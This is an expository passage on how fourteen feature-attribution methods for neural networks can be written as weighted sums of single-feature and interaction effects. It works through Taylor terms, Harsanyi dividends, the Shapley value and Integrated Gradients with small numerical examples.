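# Feature-attribution methods as weighted sums of single-feature and interaction effects

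## Attribution scores and the shared form

A feature-attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each feature of that input a number for its part in the model's output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a spreadsheet. People use these methods mostly on deep neural networks, which have so many weights and layers that reading the weights explains little about how the output depends on the input. The many existing methods started from quite different ideas, and their scores often differ for the same prediction. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) shows that the scores of fourteen well-known methods can still be written in one form, though for some of them only under added conditions. Each score is a weighted sum of the effects that single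 features have alone and the effects that groups of features have together.

### Baselines and masked inputs

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define the task as follows. A network takes an input x with features x₁ to x_n and produces one or more outputs, for instance one for each kind of object it can recognise. The user picks one output, usually the one for the correct class, and f(x) stands for its value. The method then gives each feature i an attribution score a_i, which is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it held the output down. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap in the shape of the picture, with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones.

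"Pushed up" only makes sense in comparison with an input where the feature is missing, but most networks cannot process an input with a missing pixel. Most methods therefore use a baseline, a reference input b whose values represent absent features. For images, b is often all zeros, which is a black picture. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes the reference value in one such method as a typical, uninformative background value that the user chooses.

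The choice of baseline can strongly affect the scores. As Deng, Zou and colleagues pointed out in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020), a white pixel is about 255 brightness steps from a black baseline, while a black pixel hardly differs from it. A method whose scores grow with that distance will highlight an image's white parts and miss its black parts, even when the object of interest is a black dog.

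A baseline makes it possible to switch off any combination of features. For a subset T of the features, the masked input x_T keeps the values of the features in T and sets all the others to their baseline values. It equals x when T contains every feature and b when T is empty. With n features there are 2ⁿ masked inputs, so three features give 2³ = 8.

Absence can be represented in other ways. Lundberg and Lee, for instance, average the model's output over the values that the missing features might plausibly take, given the ones that remain. They note that if the features are independent and the model is linear, this average equals the output with each missing feature set to a single fixed value. Deng and colleagues use the fixed baseline, so "masked" always means "set to b" here.

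Many methods also have a property that makes the scores easy to read as shares of something. Under completeness, the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n = f(x) − f(b)

Ancona and colleagues list two other names for the same property, "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency". Plenty of methods lack it.

### Why heatmaps of one image differ

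Some methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes slightly. Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the feature's change in value between the two.

Occlusion methods cover a pixel or patch with the baseline value, run the network again and record how far the output falls, without using gradients. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages this drop over many different states of the other features.

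Backward rules work through the network from the output to the input. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) takes the output as the last neuron's score. It then divides each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions to its activation, until the scores reach the pixels. DeepLIFT does much the same with differences from the baseline.

Gradient×Input and occlusion can give the same pixel very different scores. Suppose the output rises with the pixel's brightness and then levels off. If the pixel is very bright, the slope is zero, so Gradient×Input gives it a score of zero. Covering the pixel brings the output all the way back down, so occlusion gives it a large score. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the function is curved, so the slope at the current brightness doesn't reflect the total change in output when the pixel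 is covered.

Attribution methods mostly agree on a linear model. Samek and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), consider a weighted sum of the features with a baseline of zero. Single-feature occlusion, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and the simplest form of LRP all return the weight times the feature's value, while the gradient by itself returns only the weight. Ancona and colleagues use a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, regardless of the amounts invested. With 1,000 in the first investment and 10 in the second, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 1,050 and 100, which reverses the order. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, and they call scores relative to a baseline global.

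Samek and colleagues ran three methods on the same five photographs with the same image classifier, VGG-16, and the resulting heatmaps were visibly different. Occlusion with patches of 32 by 32 pixels gave coarse maps that marked regions. Integrated Gradients gave very fine maps in which positive and negative pixels were mixed together. LRP's maps were also finely detailed, but they had fewer negative scores and tended to mark whole parts of objects. The average heatmap file size, which they used as a rough measure of visual complexity, was about 700 bytes for occlusion, 1,800 for LRP and 5,800 for Integrated Gradients.

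They also removed pixels in order of their scores and tracked the fall in the output. With Integrated Gradients, the output fell fastest at first and then stalled. After they removed 10% of the pixels from a picture of a mountain dog, the picture had lost most of its class score but looked almost unchanged. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but these were not necessarily the pixels that showed the dog.

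A single method can also give different attributions when its settings change. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares of several sizes, only the larger squares produced a map centred on the main subject. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection from satellite radar images, treats such settings as a source of disagreement separate from the choice of method.

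*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites measurements across six methods and four benchmarks, with median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that users widely treat as interchangeable. It argues that many of these comparisons are between unlike quantities. Two methods that use different baselines, or different rules for what the model outputs when features are missing, would agree only by luck. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because two methods may share a baseline and still disagree. Explaining that disagreement requires a common set of quantities in which to express both methods.

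### Earlier unifications and the work of Deng and colleagues

Three groups had tried to bring several methods under one description before Deng and colleagues did. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee focused on the explanations that methods return. They treated each explanation as a small model that takes a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each one absent, and adds up one number per present feature. Six methods return explanations of this kind: LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input; the backward methods DeepLIFT and LRP; and Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence, which all estimate Shapley values.

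Later in the same year, Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε, a common version of LRP, and DeepLIFT with its "Rescale" rule are ordinary gradient calculations, except that they replace the slope at each nonlinear unit with a ratio of output to input, or of their differences from the baseline. With Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, this makes four methods of the type "modified gradient times input". Deng and colleagues count five, probably because Ancona and colleagues also rewrote single-feature occlusion as the input times an average slope.

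*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review by Samek and colleagues, connects several methods to a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the network near some point with a linear function. Deng and colleagues say this approach covers four methods.

All three descriptions capture little of how features act together. An additive explanation gives one number per feature but doesn't show how much of that number comes from interactions with other features. A linear approximation drops every term that multiplies two features.

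Deng and colleagues kept those terms. Their first paper, posted as a preprint in August 2020 and published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2021, covers seven methods: Gradient×Input, Occlusion-1 (which masks one feature at a time), Occlusion-patch, DeepLIFT Rescale, LRP-ε, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients. In May 2021, Deng, Zou and colleagues raised the number to fourteen in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. The 2023 version also covers fourteen, but Prediction Difference, a relative of occlusion, replaces a variant of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines. Deng, Zou and colleagues published the final version, *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions*, in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in July 2024.

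The project page of the SJTU XAI Lab, the authors' research group in Shanghai, sorts the fourteen into three families:

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient×Input, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients |
| Backward rules | LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel, Deep SHAP |
| Occlusion | Occlusion-1, Occlusion-patch, Prediction Difference, Shapley value |

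The popular methods Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation also produce heatmaps, but they do not fit the shared form because they do not divide a difference between two outputs among the input features. Deng and colleagues cite earlier proofs that both methods partly reconstruct the input image.

### Sorting Taylor terms by feature

A Taylor series rebuilds a smooth function from its derivatives at one point, the expansion point. For a function of one variable and an expansion point b it runs

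f(x) = f(b) + f′(b)·(x − b) + ½·f″(b)·(x − b)² + …

A function of several features also has mixed terms, in which the distances of different features from the baseline multiply each other. To keep track of them all, Deng and colleagues label each term with a degree vector κ, the list of powers to which the term raises each feature. With three features, κ = [2,1,0] labels the term that contains (x₁ − b₁)²·(x₂ − b₂) and leaves x₃ out. The term itself, I(κ), is a product of three factors:

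- the coefficient 1/(κ₁!·κ₂!·…·κ_n!);
- the derivative of f at the baseline, taken κ₁ times with respect to x₁, κ₂ times with respect to x₂ and so on;
- the distances x_i − b_i, each raised to the power κ_i and multiplied together.

The running example is a function small enough to do all this by hand:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 3x₁ + x₂² + 6x₁²x₂ + 2x₃

The input is (1,1,1) and the baseline is (0,0,0), so the output rises from 0 to 12. A polynomial is its own Taylor series around zero, and this one has four terms, with degree vectors [1,0,0], [0,2,0], [2,1,0] and [0,0,1]. For [2,1,0], the coefficient is 1/(2!·1!) = ½. Differentiating f twice with respect to x₁ and once with respect to x₂ gives 12, and each feature's distance from the baseline is 1. The product is 6, which is the term's value at the input.

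The next step is to group the terms by the features they contain, regardless of the powers. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a face-recognition network and a term that contains (x_eye − b_eye)²·(x_nose − b_nose)·(x_mouth − b_mouth). The term involves the set {eye, nose, mouth}. Masking any of the three features reduces its distance from the baseline to zero, so the whole term vanishes. The term therefore behaves like a logical AND, contributing only when all three features are present.

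Now collect all the terms that involve feature i and no other feature. Their sum is the single-feature effect ψ(i), which the papers call the "independent effect". For a subset S of two or more features, collect all the terms that involve exactly the features in S. Their sum is the interaction effect J(S). Every term except the constant f(b) falls into exactly one of these collections, so

f(x) = f(b) + Σ_i ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

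where i runs over all the features and S over all subsets of two or more. In the running example ψ(1) = 3, ψ(2) = 1, ψ(3) = 2 and J({1,2}) = 6. All other interaction effects are zero, and the total is 12.

A feature's first-order term is its linear Taylor term, which is only part of its single-feature effect, though the two are easily confused. In the running example, the only term that involves feature 2 alone is x₂². Its slope at the baseline is zero, so feature 2 has a first-order term of 0 but a single-feature effect of 1. For the function eˣ − 1, taken from 0 to 1, the first-order term is 1 and the single-feature effect is e − 1, about 1.72.

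Differences between the papers can cause this confusion. The 2020 and 2021 versions use separate symbols for first-order terms and higher-order single-feature terms, and they take the derivatives at the input for most methods. The 2023 version takes the derivatives at the baseline and adds both kinds of term together in ψ(i). A statement such as "this method uses only the independent effect" can therefore refer to either the linear term or the full sum.

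The single-feature effect, ψ(i) = f(x_{i}) − f(b), is the change in output when feature i alone moves from its baseline value to its actual value. Here x_{i} is the masked input that keeps only feature i. When the baseline is the expansion point, the first-order term is the change the same move would produce if the function continued in a straight line from the baseline.

The split into single-feature and interaction effects also depends on the baseline, which is easy to overlook when single-feature effects are called "independent". Take the product x₁·x₂ at the input (1,1). With the baseline (0,0), changing either feature alone has no effect, so the whole change of 1 is interaction. With the baseline (½,½), the output rises by ¾, from ¼ to 1. Each feature alone contributes ¼, and their interaction contributes the remaining ¼. Whether two features interact, and how strongly, depends on the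 function, the input and the baseline together.

### The Harsanyi dividend

These effects can also be defined without derivatives, using a measure that John Harsanyi published in 1963 for cooperative games, in which groups of players earn a joint payoff. The measure isolates the part of a group's payoff that the smaller groups inside it do not account for. In the network version, the features are the players, and the output at the masked input x_T is the payoff of T.

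*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) states the recursive definition: the Harsanyi dividend of a set is the payoff of the set minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. An equivalent formula, which *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) states for games in general, does it in one go by adding and subtracting payoffs:

H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(x_T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of features in S. For a pair {i,j}, the formula gives f(x_{i,j}) − f(x_{i}) − f(x_{j}) + f(b). It subtracts the output with each feature alone from the output with both present, then adds the baseline output back because the two subtractions remove it twice.

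In the running example the eight masked inputs give the following values.

| Features kept | Masked input | Output | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 | – |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0,1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0,0,1) | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | (1,1,0) | 10 | 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 |
| 1, 3 | (1,0,1) | 5 | 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 |
| 2, 3 | (0,1,1) | 3 | 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (1,1,1) | 12 | 12 − 3 − 1 − 2 − 6 = 0 |

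The dividends equal the effects that came out of the Taylor terms. This holds in general, as long as the Taylor series converges to f at the input and at the masked inputs. (Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative numbers and leave positive ones unchanged, do not meet this condition as they stand, because their slopes jump.)

The proof needs one observation and some counting. To shorten it, write J({i}) for ψ(i), so that J covers sets of any size.

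The observation is that masking a feature sets to zero every term that contains it. In the Taylor series of f(x_T) around b, a masked feature has distance zero from its baseline value, so each term that involves a masked feature disappears. A term that involves only features in T keeps the value it had at x. What remains is

f(x_T) = f(b) + the sum of J(R) over all non-empty subsets R of T

Substituting this expression into the alternating sum for H(S) gives one signed J(R) term for every set T that contains R and lies inside S. If S has m more features than R, then "m choose k" of these sets leave out exactly k of the m features, and each has the sign (−1)^k. By the binomial theorem, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^m. This is zero whenever m is at least 1, so every J(R) with R smaller than S cancels. The constant f(b) cancels for the same reason. When R = S, the only such set T is S itself,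 and its sign is plus, so H(S) = J(S).

Deng and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. They prove the equation for f(x_T), then cite an older result showing that only the Harsanyi dividend satisfies it for every T.

The equality means that one can compute J(S) by running the network on the 2^|S| masked inputs, without taking derivatives. However, the dividend measures only the total of an interaction effect, not the powers of the features within it. For example, 6x₁²x₂ and 6x₁x₂² have the same outputs at all the masked inputs between (0,0) and (1,1), so they have the same dividends. A rule that assigns credit to features according to their powers therefore needs the Taylor terms themselves.

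### The shared form

With the effects in hand, the central claim of Deng and colleagues fits on one line. The attribution score of feature i is

a_i = Σ_j w(i,j)·ψ(j) + Σ_S w(i,S)·J(S)

where j runs over all features and S over all subsets of two or more. The number w(i,j) is the allocation weight of feature i in the single-feature effect of j, in other words the share of that effect which the method gives to feature i. Likewise w(i,S) is the share of the interaction effect J(S) that goes to feature i. The methods all draw on the same effects and differ in their weights.

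The sums run over all features and all subsets. The form does not require w(i,j) to be zero when j is another feature, or w(i,S) to be zero when i is not in S, although one would expect both to be. Some of the fourteen methods do give a feature a share of effects that do not involve it. The shares of one effect also do not have to add up to 1. Deng and colleagues derive three principles of fair allocation from restrictions of this sort on the weights.

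Game theorists have long studied a stricter version of this form. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* describes the "Harsanyi set", which consists of all the ways to divide a payoff by sharing out each group's dividend with weights that are never negative, add up to 1, and are zero for players outside the group. Any such division satisfies completeness. The form of Deng and colleagues also shares out dividends, but it must drop these restrictions on the weights to include occlusion.

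Their own illustration is a network that recognises study rooms and has learned the function

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

Each variable is 1 if the object is in the scene and 0 if it is not. The book has a single-feature effect of 3. The desk, lamp and book have an interaction effect of 2, which appears only when all three are present. When every object is present, the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

The Shapley value gives the book its own effect and a third of the interaction effect, so the book scores 3 + ⅔. The desk and the lamp each score ⅔, their share of the interaction effect, and the three scores add up to 5. Occlusion-1 removes one object at a time. Removing the book eliminates both effects, so the book scores 3 + 2 = 5. Removing the desk or the lamp eliminates only the interaction effect, so each scores 2. These scores add up to 9, although the output changed by only 5, because Occlusion-1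 counts the interaction effect three times. Both methods use the same two effects and differ only in the weight they give the interaction effect, which is ⅓ for the Shapley value and 1 for Occlusion-1.

Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, need a weight for each Taylor term rather than one for the whole interaction effect. An interaction effect may contain several terms with different powers, and Integrated Gradients divides each term among the features in proportion to their powers. Deng and colleagues therefore also write the form with a weight for each term I(κ). They then obtain w(i,S) by dividing the total that feature i receives from the terms in S by the sum of those terms, J(S).

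That division can fail, for example when f = x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂² at the input (1,1) with baseline (0,0). The two terms are 1 and −1, so J({1,2}) = 0. Sharing each term in proportion to its powers still gives feature 1 a score of ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ and feature 2 a score of −⅓. No multiple of zero equals ⅓, so only the version with one weight per term works here.

Even where the division works, the resulting weight varies with the function and the input. Almost any list of scores is a weighted sum of the effects if the weights can be chosen after the scores are known. The shared form is informative when a method fixes its weights by a rule that can be stated beforehand, such as dividing each interaction effect equally among the features involved.

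In the study-room function every object appears to the first power, so an equal split and a split by powers come to the same thing. The running example avoids this, because its interaction term 6x₁²x₂ contains the first feature squared. Written out for feature 1, the shared form reads

a₁ = 3·w(1,1) + 1·w(1,2) + 2·w(1,3) + 6·w(1,{1,2})

and the scores of features 2 and 3 follow the same pattern with weights of their own. A method that leaves each single-feature effect with its own feature, and gives outsiders nothing, must give feature 3 a score of exactly 2. Features 1 and 2 start from 3 and 1, and the 6 that belongs to the pair is left to divide.

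## The Shapley value

The Shapley value splits the 6 equally between features 1 and 2, which gives the running example the scores 6, 4 and 2. It is defined as the average change in output when feature i is added to a random set of the other features, without reference to interaction effects or equal shares.

### Random sets and random orders

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 for cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For a network, the coalition is a set T of features, and its worth is f(x_T). The score of feature i is

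a_i = Σ p(T) · [f(x_{T∪{i}}) − f(x_T)], summed over all sets T that leave out i

with p(T) = |T|! · (n − 1 − |T|)! / n!

Here p(T) is the probability of drawing T by first choosing a size from 0 to n − 1, with every size equally likely, and then choosing one of the sets of that size, again with equal probability. For feature 1 in the running example, the empty set and {2,3} each have probability ⅓, while {2} and {3} each have probability ⅙. Adding feature 1 to these four sets raises the output by 3, 9, 9 and 3 respectively, so the score is ⅓·3 + ⅓·9 + ⅙·9 + ⅙·3 = 6.

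Shuffling the features produces the same probabilities. Put all n features in a random order and let T be the ones that come before i. Of the n! possible orders, |T|!·(n − 1 − |T|)! have exactly the features in T before i, which again gives p(T). One can therefore start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes at each step. The running example has six orders:

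| Order of arrival | Change from feature 1 | Change from feature 2 | Change from feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **6** | **4** | **2** |

Every row adds up to 12, because every order starts at f(b) and ends at f(x). The averages therefore also add up to 12, so the Shapley value satisfies completeness.

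### Why each member receives 1/|S|

In the table, the interaction effect of 6 always goes to whichever of features 1 and 2 arrives second. The same thing happens in any function. The output at a masked input x_T is f(b) plus all the effects whose features lie inside T. Subtracting this expression for T from the one for T with i added leaves

f(x_{T∪{i}}) − f(x_T) = ψ(i) + the sum of J(S) over every S that contains i and has all its other members in T

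The single-feature effect ψ(i) appears whatever T is. Since the probabilities p(T) add up to 1, feature i keeps the whole of it.

An interaction effect J(S) appears only if all the other members of S are already present when i arrives, which means that i is the last member of S to arrive. In a random order, each member of S is equally likely to be last, whatever the features outside S do. Feature i therefore collects J(S) with probability 1/|S|, and its average score is

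a_i = ψ(i) + Σ J(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S of two or more features that contain i

In the shared form, w(i,i) is 1 and w(i,j) is 0 for any other feature j. The weight w(i,S) is 1/|S| if i belongs to S and 0 if it does not.

Deng and colleagues prove the same result by counting sets. Write s for |S| and t for |T|. The effect J(S) appears in the change from i whenever T contains the other s − 1 members of S. For a given size t, there are "n − s choose t − s + 1" such sets, since the remaining members of T come from the n − s features outside S. Multiplying this number by p(T), cancelling factorials and adding over t gives the total weight of J(S):

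(s − 1)!·(n − s)!/n! · Σ (t choose s − 1), with t running from s − 1 to n − 1

This last sum equals "n choose s", or n!/(s!·(n − s)!), by the hockey-stick identity, a standard fact about Pascal's triangle. The product is (s − 1)!/s!, which is 1/s.

According to *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015), Shapley's 1953 paper started from the equal division and derived from it the formula for the average change, rather than the reverse.

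### An exact fit without derivatives

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, classify the Shapley value as a "binary features" method because it evaluates the function only at inputs where each feature has either its actual value or its baseline value. The function's behavior between those points doesn't affect the scores.

Deng and colleagues write their proof with Taylor terms, which don't exist at the kinks of a ReLU network. They suggest studying a smooth approximation of such a network. The Shapley value doesn't need this approximation, because the argument about the last arrival also works if J(S) stands for the Harsanyi dividend, which requires no derivatives. The fit is then exact for ReLU networks, decision trees and any other function that has an output at every masked input. It is also exact when masking samples the absent features from data, since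 the argument uses only one number for each subset.

The function max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two features, has no Taylor series at the input (1,1) or the baseline (0,0), because both points lie on the line x₁ = x₂, where the function has a kink. It outputs 0 with no feature present and 1 with either or both. Each feature has a single-feature effect of 1, and the dividend of the pair is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The negative dividend corrects for redundancy, since adding the second feature doesn't change the output. Each feature's Shapley value is 1 − ½ = ½, and the two values add up to the output change of 1.

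### The cost of exact computation

Calculating Shapley values exactly for an arbitrary function requires its output at all 2ⁿ masked inputs. The same outputs can be used for every feature, but each additional feature doubles the number of runs. Twenty features require about a million runs, and thirty require about a billion. If each pixel is a feature, a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 features, and the number of masked inputs has more than 15,000 digits.

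Computing Shapley values takes fewer runs if each interaction involves only a few features. If no more than two features ever interact, the outputs with at most two features present determine all the dividends. With 100 features, that takes 5,051 runs instead of 2¹⁰⁰. For a deep network, however, there is usually no way to know beforehand how many features interact at once.

A common remedy is to average the changes over a random sample of orders. Each order takes about n runs and yields one change for every feature. In the running example, the change from feature 1 is 3 or 9 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 3. The average over 100 random orders would typically miss the true score of 6 by about 0.3. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. The estimated scores still add up to exactly 12, because the changes in each order add up to 12.

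Adding 50,176 pixels one at a time in even a single order takes about 50,000 runs of the model, so users often treat patches of an image as single features. DeepSHAP instead applies the Shapley value within each layer of the network and passes the scores back through the layers.

### The symmetry axiom

Shapley obtained the equal split from a short list of axioms. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives three:

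- Efficiency: if only the players in a set T affect the payoffs, their scores add up to the payoff of T.
- Symmetry: relabelling the players relabels the scores in the same way and changes nothing else.
- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.

In a game with a single interaction, for example, these lead to equal shares. The payoff is c if all the members of S are present and 0 otherwise. Swapping two members of S leaves every payoff unchanged, so by symmetry all the members have the same score. By efficiency, their scores add up to c, so each member receives c/|S|. Efficiency also gives an outsider a score of 0, because the total for S together with the outsider must still be c.

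The masked outputs of any network, measured from f(b), are a sum of such games, one for each dividend. (When S has one member, the dividend is a single-feature effect.) By linearity, each feature's score must then be the sum of its shares, so no other method satisfies all three axioms.

Symmetry depends only on the payoffs. In the running example, the term 6x₁²x₂ equals 6 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. Swapping the two features leaves those payoffs unchanged, even though only x₁ is squared. The Shapley value therefore gives each feature 3, whereas Integrated Gradients splits the term by powers and gives feature 1 twice as much as feature 2.

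Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object to the equal split with a more extreme example, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, where both features increase from a baseline of 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 2¹⁰¹, and the Shapley value credits each feature with half. They call this split unsophisticated and intuitively incorrect, given that the formula is known.

The objection succeeds if the scores are meant to measure sensitivity. Lowering x₁ by 1% cuts the output by about 63%, while lowering x₂ by 1% cuts it by only 1%, so an equal split is misleading. But the equal split is reasonable for questions about presence and absence, because removing either feature reduces the product to zero, which makes the two equally necessary.

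Powers also depend on how the data is recorded. Suppose a spreadsheet stores z = x₁² in place of x₁. The term 6x₁²x₂ becomes 6·z·x₂. The predictions and Shapley scores stay the same, but a split in proportion to the powers changes from 2:1 to 1:1.

### Sharing out dividends in game theory

Game theorists described payoffs as shares of dividends decades before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Dehez traces the dividend to Harsanyi's 1959 work. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Harsanyi with observing, in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), that sharing each dividend equally produces the Shapley value.

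Shapley's 1953 paper already allowed unequal weights. Each player i has a weight w_i and receives the fraction w_i/Σw of the dividend of each coalition it belongs to, where the sum runs over the coalition's members. If feature 1 has weight 2 and feature 2 has weight 1, the interaction effect of 6 in the running example splits into 4 and 2, and the scores become 7, 3 and 2. The argument about arrivals still applies, except that a player with a larger weight is more likely to arrive last.

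A larger weight doesn't always mean a larger score, as Guillermo Owen noticed in 1968. With the same weights, feature 1 in the max(x₁, x₂) example receives two thirds of the negative dividend, so its score is 1 − ⅔ = ⅓, and feature 2's score is ⅔. Dehez calls this embarrassing for anyone who reads the weights as measures of importance.

Derks, Haller and Peters (2000), in *The selectope for cooperative games*, studied all the possible divisions together. A selector is a rule that picks one member of every coalition to receive the coalition's whole dividend, which produces one list of payoffs. The selectope consists of all these lists and all their weighted averages, and it equals the Harsanyi set.

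In the running example, only the pair {1,2} has an interaction effect, so a selector affects the scores only by choosing between those two features. Choosing feature 1 gives the scores (9,1,2), and choosing feature 2 gives (3,7,2). The selectope is the line segment between these two points, and the Shapley value (6,4,2) is its midpoint.

Each order of arrival defines a selector that picks the last member of each coalition to arrive. With three players there are 6 orders but 24 selectors, since each of the three pairs allows two choices and the full set allows three. One selector picks player 1 from {1,2}, player 2 from {2,3} and player 3 from {1,3}. No order of arrival defines this selector, because player 1 would have to arrive after player 2, player 2 after player 3, and player 3 after player 1. The selectope can therefore contain divisions that averaging over orders cannot produce.

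Dehez reports that Peter Hammer, Uri Peled and Sorensen introduced and named the "selectope" in a Belgian operations research journal in 1977. Vasil'ev studied the same set independently in Russian papers of 1975 and 1978. Derks and colleagues, who later popularised the set, did not know about Vasil'ev's work.

Game theorists have also let the shares depend on the game itself. One rule divides each dividend in proportion to the members' individual values. In the running example, features 1 and 2 have single-feature effects of 3 and 1, so they receive 4.5 and 1.5 of the interaction effect, and the scores are 7.5, 2.5 and 2. This rule is not linear, because adding another function can change the proportions.

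Deng and colleagues cite Harsanyi's 1963 paper for the dividend but none of the later work on the selectope, which used allocation weights before 2023. Their contribution was to derive such weights for methods that nobody had designed to divide a payoff, such as Occlusion-1 and Gradient×Input.

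## Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients

Integrated Gradients splits the interaction term 6x₁²x₂ in proportion to the features' powers, so its scores for the running example are 7, 3 and 2, while the Shapley values are 6, 4 and 2. However, the method's definition uses only gradients, with no explicit reference to interactions or powers.

### The average gradient along a line

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients to correct a fault in the plain gradient, which is zero wherever the output has levelled off. Its example is a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

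Their remedy is to move all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and to average the slope along the way. The score is the feature's change from its baseline value times this average:

a_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the line already covered. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

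In the running example, the line consists of the points (α, α, α), and each feature changes by 1. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, and the average of α² is ⅓.

| Feature | Slope | Slope on the line | Average, and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 12x₁x₂ | 3 + 12α² | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 2 | 2x₂ + 6x₁² | 2α + 6α² | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The scores add up to 12, the full change in output. Completeness always holds because, in each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement. Over the whole line, these changes add up to f(x) − f(b), and each feature's part of that total is its score.

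The same argument works for any path from b to x, not just a straight one. For example, switching on three features in the order 1, 2, 3 follows the edges of a cube from (0,0,0) to (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and then (1,1,1). The Shapley value averages the scores from the paths for every order, while Integrated Gradients uses the cube's diagonal. Economists knew the diagonal version as the Aumann–Shapley method, which divides the cost of a project among participants with different demands.

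In practice, users approximate the integral by averaging gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually come within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. To check the approximation, they advise comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output. For the running example, where the total should be 12, ten evenly spaced points that end at the input give 13.03, and a hundred give 12.10. The individual scores can still be wrong when the total is correct, because errors in different features' scores can cancel.

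### Weights by degree

The allocation weights follow from integrating a single Taylor term I(κ) along the line. Let k be the term's total degree, κ₁ + … + κ_n. At a fraction α of the way along the line, each feature's distance from the baseline is α times its final distance. The term multiplies k of these distances together, so its value at that point is α^k · I(κ).

Differentiating the term with respect to x_i brings down a factor κ_i and removes one of the k distances. Multiplying by x_i − b_i, as the definition requires, puts that distance back at its full length, without the α. The result is

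(x_i − b_i) · slope = κ_i · α^(k−1) · I(κ)

The integral of α^(k−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so feature i receives κ_i/k of the term.

The method is also linear, as Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, emphasise, so the scores from the separate terms can be added up. As long as the Taylor series converges suitably along the line, the score of feature i is therefore

a_i = Σ κ_i/(κ₁ + … + κ_n) · I(κ), summed over all Taylor terms

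If a term involves only feature i, κ_i equals the sum of the degrees, so the feature receives the whole term. Feature i therefore receives all of its single-feature effect ψ(i). A term without feature i has κ_i = 0 and adds nothing to the feature's score. The shares of each term add up to 1, so completeness follows again.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this one-term calculation and prove that, under linearity and a continuity condition, it determines the whole method. Deng and colleagues instead take the Taylor series of the gradient, integrate it, and match the results to the terms of f.

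The weights follow from percentage changes. At each point on the line, all the distances grow by the same percentage. When x₁ and x₂ each grow by 1%, the growth in x₁ raises 6x₁²x₂ by about 2% and the growth in x₂ raises it by 1%, so x₁ gets twice as much of the term as x₂. Writing the term as 6·x₁·x₁·x₂ and giving each of the three variable factors an equal share of the 6 produces the same split. The Shapley value instead divides the term equally between the two features.

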